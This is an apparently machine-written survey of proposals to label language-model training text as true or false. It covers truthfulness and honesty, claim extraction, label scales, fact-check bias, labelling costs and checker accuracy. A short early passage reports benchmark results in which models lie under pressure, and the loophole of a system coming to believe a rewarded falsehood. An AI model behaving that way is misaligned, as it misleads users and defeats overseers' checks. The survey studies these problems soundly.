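# Training language models on truth labels when the labellers cannot check the claims

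## The proposal to label training text as true or false

A truth label records whether the claims in a passage of a language model's training text are true, false, mixed or unknown. Several researchers have proposed adding these labels so that a model learns the difference between true and false writing and its users can then ask for only the true kind. Most of the problems come from the labeller, which is the person, program or other model that assigns the labels. A labeller often cannot check a claim, and a model may learn something other than truth from the labels.

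### Why models repeat false statements

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model goes through a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and at each point assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that did come next, whether or not the text is true. If people who write about broken mirrors usually go on to mention seven years of bad luck, the model learns to predict those words, even though breaking a mirror doesn't cause bad luck.

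Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, illustrated this argument with real answers from GPT-3, including that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that people use 10% of their brains. They distinguished these misconceptions from the model's arithmetic errors, which come from predicting text badly and so should become rarer as models grow. Because the misconceptions come from predicting text well, there is no reason to expect a larger model to stop repeating them.

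They called the argument speculative, and the evidence since then is mixed. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, at first fell as models grew, but Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that still larger models reversed the trend. A strong predictor can apparently also get better at recognising the settings in which people write accurately. But the pretraining objective still favours a falsehood wherever a human writer would probably have written one.

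Imitation is only one source of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that pretraining would lead to false output even if the training text contained no errors. The proof turns any language model into a true-or-false classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, less two corrections that are small in the cases of interest. The classifier is bound to do badly on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Truth labels are better suited to falsehoods that a model picked up from people. They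 would do little about errors like these, since a label on one person's birthday carries no information about anybody else's.

### Truthfulness and honesty

"Truthful" and "honest" are near synonyms in ordinary speech, but the literature on language models keeps them apart. Evans and colleagues define them, along with a third term, as conditions on every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
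- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest system is therefore truthful only when its beliefs are true. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard, partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also saw a loophole in honesty, since a system rewarded in training both for being honest and for making a particular false statement can collect both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

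Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the distinction mathematically. A truthful answer gives the actual value of whatever the question is about, while an honest answer gives the value that is most probable under the system's own model of the world, given what it has observed. They proved that in suitable environments the two are the same for a system that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer. Without that capability or information, a system can give an honest answer that is untrue. For example, a model whose training text contained only the misconception about mirrors could honestly repeat it.

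A model can also be accurate without being honest. Ren and colleagues put each of 30 models in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false, then asked about the same fact several times in a neutral way to check for a consistent belief. They counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted that belief. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose steeply with the computation spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are out of date, but the difference between accuracy and honesty matters for truth labels. Even a flawless set of labels would leave open whether a model states what it has learned when it has a reason to say something false.

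### Three versions of the proposal

Evans and colleagues suggested including texts annotated for truthfulness in a language model's training data. The annotations might be a by-product, as when users of a social network flag false posts, or people might write them for the purpose. This was one of several suggestions for changing what a model imitates. Others were to filter the training text and give more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts, and to add material that helps settle whether statements are true, such as maps, sensor readings and databases. Evans and colleagues regarded changes to the training text as more expensive than careful prompting or a small amount of extra training at the end. They also noted that the method depends on humans as the source of ground truth, and that humans have trouble judging claims they could not have produced themselves. They gave the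 example of a hunter-gatherer asked to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The same limit applies to all later versions of the proposal.

In November 2023, Roger Dearnaley's post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* proposed running an automated classifier over the entire pretraining set and putting tags around every sentence in which the writer is being deceitful or recommends deceit, but not around sentences that warn against it. The post responds to experiments on conditional training, in which a model pretrains on text containing labels that can later be used to steer what it writes. A model trained on the tagged text will produce the opening tag when it is about to write something deceitful, and the developer can prevent this by setting the tag's probability to zero. The developer can also use the tag's original probability to see, token by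 token, how close the model came to deceit. Dearnaley argued that the labelling was feasible because the classifier only has to catch people who wrote in the past with no thought of evading it, rather than a machine trying to evade it.

The version closest to the subject's usual name came from Oleg Trott. Trott (2024), in *Recursion in AI is scary. But let's talk solutions*, wanted to direct a very capable AI through its prompt alone, with no rewards or punishments. The prompt would describe an AI whose purpose is to do what its creators would have wanted after careful thought, and the model would continue the text. This scheme is only as good as the model's predictions, and much of the internet is fiction, fabrication or error. Trott therefore proposed labelling some of the training text "true" and some "false", and leaving the rest as "unknown". While the model writes, the operator holds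 the label fixed ("clamps" it) at "true". In later discussion, Trott described the label as a special token in front of each paragraph, with "mixed" as a possible fourth value. Trott searched for earlier statements of the idea and found none. A commenter eventually traced it to private conversations with other AI researchers, but Evans and colleagues had published the core of it three years before Trott.

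Dearnaley's tags and Trott's labels set the labeller different tasks. Deceit depends on what the writer believed and intended, while falsehood depends on how things are. Someone who sincerely warns a friend that broken mirrors bring bad luck writes a falsehood without deceit, and so does a novelist. A seller who lists only a car's good points may deceive a buyer without writing one false sentence. To assign a deceit tag, a labeller has to infer the writer's motives from the text, whereas assigning a truth label requires knowledge of the subject. In the terms used above, Dearnaley's tags aim at something like honesty and Trott's at truthfulness. A perfect deceit classifier would therefore let through the errors that Evans and colleagues worried about, since the people who spread popular misconceptions mostly believe them.

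The first objection to Trott came from a reader, who argued that AI companies train on enormous quantities of poor text because there isn't enough of anything better, and that nobody could plausibly produce as much perfectly labelled text. Trott replied that the proposal only requires labels on enough text to teach the concept, and that everything else stays "unknown". The reader accepted that this made more sense.

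The reply seems right about cost, and it has some support from Dearnaley, who says the conditional-training experiments still worked quite well when only a fraction of the text carried labels. Those experiments, however, dealt with simple kinds of bad behaviour that a cheap classifier can spot with high accuracy, which it cannot do for false claims. Trott was also assuming a future learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Labelling fewer paragraphs also makes the result depend more on how the model extends the labels to the rest.

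*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method that does not require the labeller to decide whether a claim is true. It would convert most training text into records of the form "source S asserted X", with details such as the date. Such a record is true even when X is false. The method reserves the direct form, "X", for measurements, computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose probability the model must work out for itself. The model then has to judge how far the truth of X would explain why people assert it. The method therefore relies on the model's inference instead of the labeller's judgement. It also assumes that truth is usually the best explanation of what people assert, which the paper presents as a premise that needs testing. The paper specifies what the conversion step must achieve but does not supply a finished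 algorithm for it.

### What a label could teach

Suppose somebody has labelled a fair sample of text and a model has learned to predict the labels. The model might have learned any of three things.

A truth-tracking model gives verdicts that vary with the facts, even where most sources or the labeller are wrong. A consensus-following model gives the verdict that most sources in the training text, or most accepted authorities, would give. A model that relies on credibility cues judges a text by features of its wording, format or source that make it seem reliable whatever it claims.

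An invented example shows how they differ. A town has a stone bridge that dates from 1790, as the builder's accounts in the county archive prove. Nearly everyone believes the bridge is Roman, and the guidebooks and encyclopedias describe it that way. Three texts mention it. The first is the bare sentence "The bridge dates from 1790." The second is an encyclopedia entry about "a well-preserved example of Roman provincial engineering". The third is a forum post that reads "lol its a stone bridge, u can literally walk over it".

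| Text | Truth-tracking | Consensus-following | Credibility cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sentence: the bridge dates from 1790 | True | False | Unclear, since the wording offers little to go on |
| Encyclopedia entry: the bridge is Roman | False | True | True |
| Forum post: the bridge is stone | True | True | False |

The encyclopedia entry can show that a model has failed to learn truth, but not whether the model relied on common opinion or on prose style. The forum post identifies the model that relies on prose style. Only the bare sentence tests the facts against common opinion with little influence from style. The table omits uncontroversial facts in decent prose because they would come out "true" in every column and so could not distinguish the models. Much reliable writing is of this kind, and a cautious labeller will label mostly that. Worse, a labeller who never visits the archive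 will mark the bare sentence false and the encyclopedia entry true, so the labels themselves will favour consensus.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) points out that ordinary text mixes truth with style, topic and how often a claim occurs. To study truth alone, the paper uses a toy world in which each subject has one correct attribute. Each training example contains two claims, and either both are correct or both have attributes drawn at random. A model that can tell from the first claim which kind of example it is reading can predict the second better, so training encourages it to represent truth even without truth labels. A truth label in effect states in the text which kind of example it is. A model trained on web text could mistake style or popularity for what the label marks, but the toy world contains nothing else that could be mistaken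 for it.

The ambiguity remains even when every label is correct. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are correct. The model may learn to predict whether code works or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies score perfectly in training and give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper's theorems concern feedback on a system's answers rather than labels in pretraining text, but a model trained on truth labels could likewise learn to predict either what is true or what the labeller would say.

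A model may also switch between different interpretations of the labels during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models a few obvious claims labelled "true" or "false", such as one about the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then asked the models to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, for instance that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that labels claims by whether they sound true will fail this test. When Wen and colleagues tested successive snapshots of the same models during pretraining, the models switched back and forth between labelling claims by what is true and by what sounds true, with no steady improvement. The test does not separate popularity from style, since both help to make a claim sound true. Some surprising truths also cannot show whether a model does more than follow its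 sources. Most people may well get Mercury's day wrong, but astronomy texts get it right, so a model that merely follows those texts could pass.

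## Deciding what to label and what it costs

A truth label can cover anything from a whole website to a single claim. Labels on large units are cheap, but they give true and false statements the same label. Smaller units separate them, but splitting the text into those units introduces errors.

### From websites to single claims

Developers already treat some websites as more reliable than others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, judged it impractical for people to filter trillions of tokens of pretraining text by hand. They described an easier method, in which the developer shows the model more text from the most reliable sources. Labelling a website takes very little work, since one decision covers every page. But a newspaper's accurate and inaccurate reports get the same label, and a model trained on such labels mostly learns which sources have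 a good reputation.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) labels whole documents. Each of its 23.6 billion web pages has a label for "technical correctness" and eleven others for attributes such as topic and format. The average page is about a thousand tokens long, so a single label covers many statements. Trott wanted a label on each paragraph, and Dearnaley wanted tags around sentences.

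There is some evidence that labelling smaller units works better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing whole documents from the pretraining text with removing only the offending tokens, as ways to keep a model from acquiring unwanted capabilities. Removing tokens gave a better trade-off between losing the unwanted capabilities and keeping the rest, and it didn't need perfect labels. However, those experiments removed medical capabilities as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones, and the words themselves usually reveal a medical topic but not a falsehood.

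An invented paragraph shows what each unit loses. It comes from a county tourist guide of 2011:

> The stone bridge dates from 1790. Some shopkeepers say the council plans to sell it. It is the loveliest bridge in the county, and 4,000 vehicles cross it every day.

Suppose the date is right and the shopkeepers do say this, but the council has no such plan. The traffic figure was accurate in 2011, but traffic has doubled since.

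| Unit | Label | What the label loses |
|---|---|---|
| Website: the tourist guide | True, because the guide is generally reliable | Every error on the site |
| Document: the page about the town | Mixed | Which paragraphs contain the errors |
| Paragraph | Mixed | Which sentence is at fault |
| Sentence about the date | True | Nothing |
| Sentence about the shopkeepers | True, as a report of what they say | That the rumour is false |
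| Sentence about beauty and traffic | False | That half of it is an opinion, and that the figure was once right |
| Claim: the bridge dates from 1790 | True | Nothing |
| Claim: some shopkeepers say the council plans to sell the bridge | True | That the rumour is false |
| Claim: the bridge is the loveliest in the county | No truth value | Nothing |
| Claim: 4,000 vehicles cross the bridge every day | False today | That it was true in 2011 |

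Labelling individual claims gives the most precise labels, but it misses passages that mislead by omission, like the car seller's list of good points.

### Splitting text into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a program that splits text into checkable claims. It cuts the text into sentences and keeps the neighbouring sentences as context. A language model then discards sentences with nothing to check and trims the uncheckable parts from others. Next, the model looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year. If the context would not lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify drops the sentence. Otherwise the model rewrites it as one or more claims that make sense alone, and puts any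 words it has inferred in square brackets.

The claims in a text are hard to count. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" makes two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could keep splitting it down to "California exists". They ran four extraction methods on the same collection of chatbot answers and got between about 7,400 and 27,700 claims. In the largest set, 11% of the claims did not follow from the source. The method that extracted the fewest claims missed 44% of the checkable information.

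A claim can also lose its meaning when it is separated from its sentence. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" produces a second claim about an unidentified "he", which a program can repair by restoring the name. Sometimes the source itself is vague, so there is no missing detail to restore. *TriQua* (2026) therefore counts a phrase such as "other conferences" as an extraction error only if the source identifies the conferences.

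Other losses are harder to spot. Suppose John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast about electric cars. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes health care regulation and mark the claim false. To measure this problem, Metropolitansky and Larson compared the verdict on each claim with the verdict on a version that included as much context as possible. Even with Claimify, which did best, the two verdicts differed for about 12% of claims.

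Splitting therefore involves a conflict between isolating a fact and restoring its context, as *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes. Too little splitting also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was not split, the checker tended to accept all of it on evidence for one part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only if the checker has evidence for each piece and judges the pieces reliably. Otherwise, errors on the pieces make the verdict on the whole statement worse.

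### Text with no plain truth value

Many statements cannot be labelled true or false, even after careful splitting into separate claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators compared each claim with web pages from approved sources. The evidence supported 48.6% of the claims and refuted 13.1%. It was not enough to decide another 29.2%, although the annotators almost always had pages to read. The remaining 9.1% were opinions or other statements that nobody could check.

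Much of the difficulty comes from facts changing over time. The answers to 46% of the questions could change, so Niwa and colleagues tied every label to a date. Labellers of a training corpus have to choose whether to judge claims as of the date of writing or as of the present. If they use the present, they will mark the tourist guide's accurate traffic count false, along with much old journalism that was accurate when written. If they use the date of writing, they need evidence from that time, which a web search may not return. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by giving their checkers the date of each claim and limiting Google searches to earlier pages. Including the date in the label seems best, since a model can then learn that the traffic count was true in 2011.

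Fontana and colleagues also supplied the author's name for the roughly 70% of claims where they had it. A checker needs to know the speaker to judge a sentence such as "I voted against the bill". But the researchers also wanted the name as a sign of credibility, because unreliable people make more false claims. A checker that uses names this way will mark down a true statement from a disreputable author, and training on that label will pass the prejudice on to the model.

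Quotations and conjectures contain one claim inside another. "Some shopkeepers say the council plans to sell the bridge" is true, but the part after "say" is false. "The bridge may have replaced an earlier one" is hard to get wrong, but it makes a stronger claim if the splitter removes "may have". The labeller should judge what the writer asserts and label the inner claim separately if it matters. The method of Bengio and colleagues avoids this choice by turning most text into records of who asserted what.

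An ironic writer means the opposite of the literal words, so a splitter that extracts those words will attribute the wrong claim to the writer. Fiction needs its own label, because a novel's statement that a detective lives in Baker Street is not an error, and calling it "unknown" would suggest that more research could settle it.

People often word checkable claims as personal beliefs, so a labeller can't drop everything that sounds like an opinion. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) assembled 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had judged, and used a language model to remove those that text alone could not settle. A language model still classed 60% of the remaining claims as worded as opinions.

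### Two labels, four labels or a number

The simplest scale has only "true" and "false", so labellers must misclassify every claim that is neither. Fontana and colleagues sorted fact-checkers' ratings this way, counting "mostly true" as true, and "unproven" and all mixtures of true and false as false. That may suit a test of fact-checking programs, but using these labels in training text would teach a model that unproven claims are false.

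Trott's four values (true, false, mixed and unknown) avoid this. "Mixed" means the unit contains both true and false claims, so it should become rare as units get smaller. "Unknown" means the labeller doesn't have enough evidence to decide, and splitting the text doesn't fix that. Middle values also cause disputes. *MUCH* (2025), a collection of labelled claims from language models' answers, uses only two labels because a neutral one had caused most of the disagreements between annotators.

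Labels can be numbers that show degrees of doubt. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) places claims on a scale from −1 (false) to +1 (true), with 0 for complete uncertainty. Four language models read a professional fact-check and score the claim, and the final score is the average of their scores. Whether the claim is true and whether it misleads by leaving something out are scored separately, and the worst score decides the overall rating. The penalty for a checker tested on these claims is the square of its error, so rating a true claim as false gives a penalty of 4, while rating it as completely uncertain gives a penalty of 1.

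These scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.7 can be treated as a probability only if somebody confirms that about 70% of the claims with that score are true. Each probability must also apply to a single claim. "The bridge is made of stone and was built by the Romans" is half right, but the probability that the whole sentence is true is close to zero. Storing a probability for each claim, with a separate mark for text that makes no claim, would probably be most flexible. A developer could then decide later how sure the labeller must be before a claim counts as "true".

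### What human fact-checkers have covered

Published fact-checks provide ready-made labels, but there are few of them. Saju and colleagues cite a 2021 figure that more than 400 organisations together produced about 110,000 a year. Many of these organisations publish their verdicts in ClaimReview, a standard format that search engines can read. Rothermel and colleagues collected about 398,000 ClaimReview records from January 2016 to March 2026.

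*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) marked about 240 million short stretches of text that state facts, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so that a language model could look the facts up instead of memorising them. That is roughly 600 for every fact-check in ten years of ClaimReview, and many of those fact-checks concern rumours that no encyclopedia would mention.

Fact-checkers also choose claims that are likely to be false and to do harm. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) drew 236,954 ClaimReview records. Fact-checkers had rated more than 75% of the claims in them false or misleading. In the part of the collection they analysed, nearly 30% of claims were about politics and government and 17% about health. About 30% of claims came from social media. Of the 60,000 English-language claims that Fontana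 and colleagues used, 90% were labelled false, partly because they counted mixed and unproven claims as false. Rothermel and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a claim to be true, leave out nothing important and use any pictures in their proper context. Only about 0.3% of the records yielded a claim that passed.

A checker trained on such data learns the wrong base rate, which is the share of claims that are false. If 90% of its training examples are false, it will give a claim a 90% chance of being false when it has no other evidence. False claims are much rarer in ordinary text. Even in the answers that Niwa and colleagues collected, which dealt with misinformation, only 21% of the claims that received a true or false verdict were false. If the real share in a corpus were 5%, the checker should start with odds of 1 to 19 that a claim is false, but it starts with odds of 9 to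 1, so it is likely to flag many true claims.

A developer who knows what share of claims in real documents are true can correct the model's odds by arithmetic. It is harder to correct for which true claims fact-checkers choose to cover. They confirm statements that somebody doubted, and almost never publish an article to confirm an undisputed fact, such as that a bridge is made of stone. Training data drawn from their work therefore contains few of the plain truths that fill most documents.

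Rothermel and colleagues had too few true claims, so they had language models rewrite false claims as correct ones. This balances true and false claims, but a checker might then learn to recognise machine-written corrections. To reduce this risk, they discarded the 23% of rewritten claims that did not read like something people would share. A random sample of the corpus, checked by people, would give a better estimate of the base rate and would also include plain truths.

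### The cost of labelling a corpus

The collection that Hojel and colleagues labelled is a realistic test case because it contains 24 trillion tokens. The number of claims in it has to be assumed. Feldman and colleagues found about 80 factual stretches per thousand tokens in Wikipedia, but only about 22 per thousand in a larger set of educational web pages. At an assumed 20 claims per thousand tokens, the collection would contain 480 billion claims, or about 20 per document. This total could easily be several times too high or too low, since extraction methods differ almost fourfold in the number of claims they find in the same text.

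Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for human checking, because three people had to look through evidence for each one. At that price, checking all 480 billion claims in the corpus would cost $3.6 trillion. The annotators of *MUCH* worked far faster, at about 350 claims an hour, but even at that speed the corpus would take nearly 1.4 billion hours.

Language models are cheaper than human labellers, but the saving depends on the task. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) puts the cost of marking errors in its set of model answers at $535, against a rough estimate of $3,000 for a similar set labelled by people. For MUCH, the whole automatic annotation cost about $50. People would need an estimated 100 hours to label the full set, which at their labelling speed implies about 35,000 claims, so the automatic annotation cost roughly 0.14 cents per claim. The calculation below rounds this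 to 0.1 cents for a check without web search and assumes 1 cent for a check with one search, including the cost of reading the results. Both figures are assumptions, not current list prices. One set-up that Metropolitansky and Larson tested used five searches per claim, which would cost several times as much.

| Method | Cost for 24 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| People check every claim | $3.6 trillion |
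| A model checks every claim with one web search | $4.8 billion |
| A model checks every claim without search | $480 million |
| A model checks every claim without search, then searches for the least certain 5% | $720 million |
| A model checks one document in a thousand with search, and the rest stay "unknown" | $4.8 million |
| A model checks 60,000 documents with search, and a small model learns to label the rest | About $3.6 million |

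Using a cheap first pass saves 85% of the cost of searching for every claim. The 5% figure is an assumption, and the method works only if the first checker has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong. If it accepts a popular misconception with high confidence, that claim will never reach the search stage.

Labelling only a sample, as Trott suggested, lets the labeller spend more on each claim. The $4.8 million in the table could instead pay for people to check 640,000 claims at Niwa and colleagues' price. The developer would have to choose the documents at random, or the sample would repeat the fact-checkers' bias towards certain kinds of claim.

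The last row of the table relies on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the labels of a larger one. To find facts, Feldman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark 60,000 documents, then trained two much smaller models on these examples to mark the rest. Checking the claims in 60,000 documents with a web search would cost only about $12,000. Most of the expense comes from running the small model over the whole corpus. Hojel and colleagues needed about 90,000 hours on graphics processors to label their 23.6 billion documents with a model of half a billion parameters, which would cost $180,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The table also assumes that labelling one claim takes as much work as labelling one document, which multiplies this cost by 20.

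These savings are real, but the small model may not be doing the same task as the large one. It can learn to find factual statements from the text alone. But whether a statement is true depends on facts elsewhere, and a small model without search has memorized few of them, so it has to rely on how the text sounds.

Hojel and colleagues' results fit this worry. They trained a small model on labels from a larger one, and measured how well the larger model agreed with two other language models, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score was 0.88 for broad subject matter but 0.52 for technical correctness, the lowest of all twelve categories.

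## How accurately claims can be checked

Published scores for claim checkers range from no better than guessing to about 90%. Much of the difference comes from the evidence the checker finds, and some comes from the wording of the test claims. When false claims are rare in the text being labelled, even a fairly accurate checker can be wrong about most of the claims it marks false.

### One claim, step by step

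*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple checker built to compare language models. The model splits a complex claim into simpler ones, and the checker searches Google for the original claim and keeps the title and snippet of the top result. The model then summarises the relevant facts and gives a verdict of true or false, with reasons.

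Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, built a more cautious checker and saved the output of every step, so they could see where each error arose. One of their test claims was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, had been declared as of 11 March 2020. The correct verdict is "refuted". The checker handled the claim as follows:

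1. The program used the claim itself as the search query. It ran one search for matching words and another for passages with a similar meaning, then merged the two lists.
2. A small model ranked the passages by relevance, and the program kept at most eight. They included a statement that the county had no confirmed cases on that date.
3. A language model acting as judge read the claim and the passages. It could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information", and it correctly answered "refuted".
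4. The program tested this verdict against a set of rules. One rule is meant for claims that report what somebody said, and the word "declared" set it off. The model now had to confirm that the evidence established the speaker, the statement and its date. It did not, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

In a training corpus this claim would get the label "unknown", although the checker had found the right evidence and read it correctly. But the rules also catch errors. The same judge received a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. Its reasoning was that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". A rule detected the contradiction but could only make the checker abstain.

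### Supported by a document, or true

Both of these checkers look for their own evidence, whereas a grounded check tests only whether a supplied document supports the claim. The hypothetical stone bridge dates from 1790, but every guidebook describes it as Roman. If the supplied document is a guidebook, the claim that the bridge is Roman passes a grounded check and the claim that it dates from 1790 fails.

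LLM-AggreFact is a public leaderboard for grounded checks. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, many of them sentences that language models wrote when summarising documents or answering questions. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that their program scored 79.5%, level with the best system on the leaderboard. It asks two or three commercial models questions about each claim and combines the answers with a fixed formula. On average across the datasets, it accepted 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore and keep its code secret, but they released its verdict on every test claim so that anyone can recompute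 the score.

In normal use GauntletScore also searches the web and weighs sources against each other. Hobbs and Hinson switched this off for the test because the benchmark supplies the document. The 79.5% therefore doesn't measure how well the program can find out what is true. It is still relevant to truth labels, because a checker that searches for evidence must then compare the claim with what it found, and it can make the same mistakes in that comparison.

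Two of the three models are cheap and read every claim. When both were highly confident that the document supported a claim, the program accepted the claim without running the third. It accepted 20% of the claims this way, and 98.7% of those were supported, compared with 78% of all claims in the test. A labeller that can leave the other 80% as "unknown" could therefore produce much more accurate "true" labels than the overall score suggests.

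### The same checker on different subjects

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran nine models on four sets of claims:

- SciFact has biomedical claims that experts wrote, with about 5,000 scientific abstracts as possible evidence.
- ClimateCheck has claims about the climate from social media, with about 394,000 abstracts.
- AVeriTeC has claims from fact-checking websites, with evidence from web pages.
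- ClimateFEVER has real-world claims about the climate, with evidence from Wikipedia.

The models were scored by macro-F1. The F1 for a verdict such as "refuted" is high only if the model gives that verdict to most of the claims that deserve it and to few others. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 competition for claim checkers, had the best average. The table compares it with random guessing and with classifiers that were given the claim but no evidence.

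| Claims | Random guessing | Best trained classifier that saw only the claim | SANCTUARY, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

SANCTUARY's score fell from 0.70 on SciFact to 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which is no better than guessing. The size of the fall is uncertain, because the paper also lists F1 scores for each verdict on ClimateCheck that average about 0.51. The classifiers that saw only the claim did better on ClimateCheck than either figure.

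Usmanova and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to retrieval. Experts wrote SciFact's claims in much the same terms as the abstracts, but people on social media use slang and hashtags. ClimateCheck's claims share only about half as many words with the relevant abstracts as SciFact's do, so a search often returns the wrong abstracts. When they gave two Llama 3.1 models the evidence human annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across the four datasets.

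That gain may somewhat overstate what a better search could achieve. As Pavlíček and colleagues point out, an annotator's evidence in AVeriTeC can include the fact-checker's own conclusion, which an ordinary web page would not. But retrieval is still a serious problem for anyone labelling a web corpus, where subject and writing style change from page to page. The developer would need to measure accuracy separately for medical pages, local news, forum posts and so on, because a single figure would hide differences like the one between SciFact and ClimateCheck.

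### What the wording gives away

A classifier can do well without any evidence. The best such classifier on ClimateCheck scored 0.61, and a much simpler one, which adds up a weight for each word in the claim, scored 0.59.

The result shows that the wording of ClimateCheck's claims predicts their labels, perhaps because false climate claims keep repeating the same few phrases. It doesn't show that evidence is useless, because the comparison favours the classifiers. They had trained on about 2,600 labelled claims from ClimateCheck itself, whereas SANCTUARY's developers had built it for other kinds of claims. How well wording predicts labels also depends on how researchers collected the claims. The word-weighing classifier beat random guessing by about 27 points on ClimateCheck but by only 6 or 7 on SciFact.

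A small model that learns to imitate a more careful checker's labels could pick up the same shortcut. Its developer would probably test it on labelled claims it had not seen, and it would pass, because those claims are worded in the same ways as the training claims. A better test uses pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. "The bridge dates from 1790" and "The bridge dates from 1690" sound equally plausible, so a model that relies on wording will give both the same label and get one wrong.

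Large language models can also judge a claim without evidence, but they can draw on what they remember from pretraining as well. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the others in their study, on small samples from two of the datasets. They used the same prompt each time and changed only the evidence.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Accuracy on 63 AVeriTeC claims | Accuracy on 55 ClimateCheck claims |
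|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from a simple word-matching search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Passages chosen by human annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Memory probably accounts for a good deal of the 81.0%. AVeriTeC dates from 2023, so the model may well have read about many of the claims in pretraining, and may have read the fact-checks too.

The 38.1% is harder to explain, since a strong model should be able to ignore a useless passage. One likely reason is that the model was checking claims against the retrieved passages rather than checking whether they were true. In Usmanova and colleagues' prompts, "not enough information" means that the evidence is insufficient to decide. If the search returns irrelevant passages, that is the right answer about the passages, but it counts as an error when the claim is known to be false. A developer who wants truth labels should therefore ask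 about the claim itself and let the model use what it learned in training, although this will include any misconceptions it picked up.

### Finding the evidence and using it

Usmanova and colleagues' results suggest that a checker with the right evidence would do well. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this directly on 293 claims with one 9-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. They first let the checker search a tiny store containing only the annotators' evidence. The judge received all of this evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

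The checker's accuracy was 81.0% on FEVER, whose claims people wrote from Wikipedia, 74.2% on a harder version called FEVER 2.0, and 65.0% on AVeriTeC. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66% on AVeriTeC, because 66 of the 100 claims were refuted. But that program would get every other kind of claim wrong, so when all four verdicts count equally it scores 25%, compared with 57.6% for the checker.

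In most of the remaining errors on these small stores, the checker had the evidence but used it wrongly. In 34 cases it answered "not enough information" when the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted", and in 33 of those the judge had all the annotators' evidence. In 18 of the 33, the program's rules overturned the judge's verdict, as in the Milwaukee case. Without the rules, accuracy on AVeriTeC would have been 71%.

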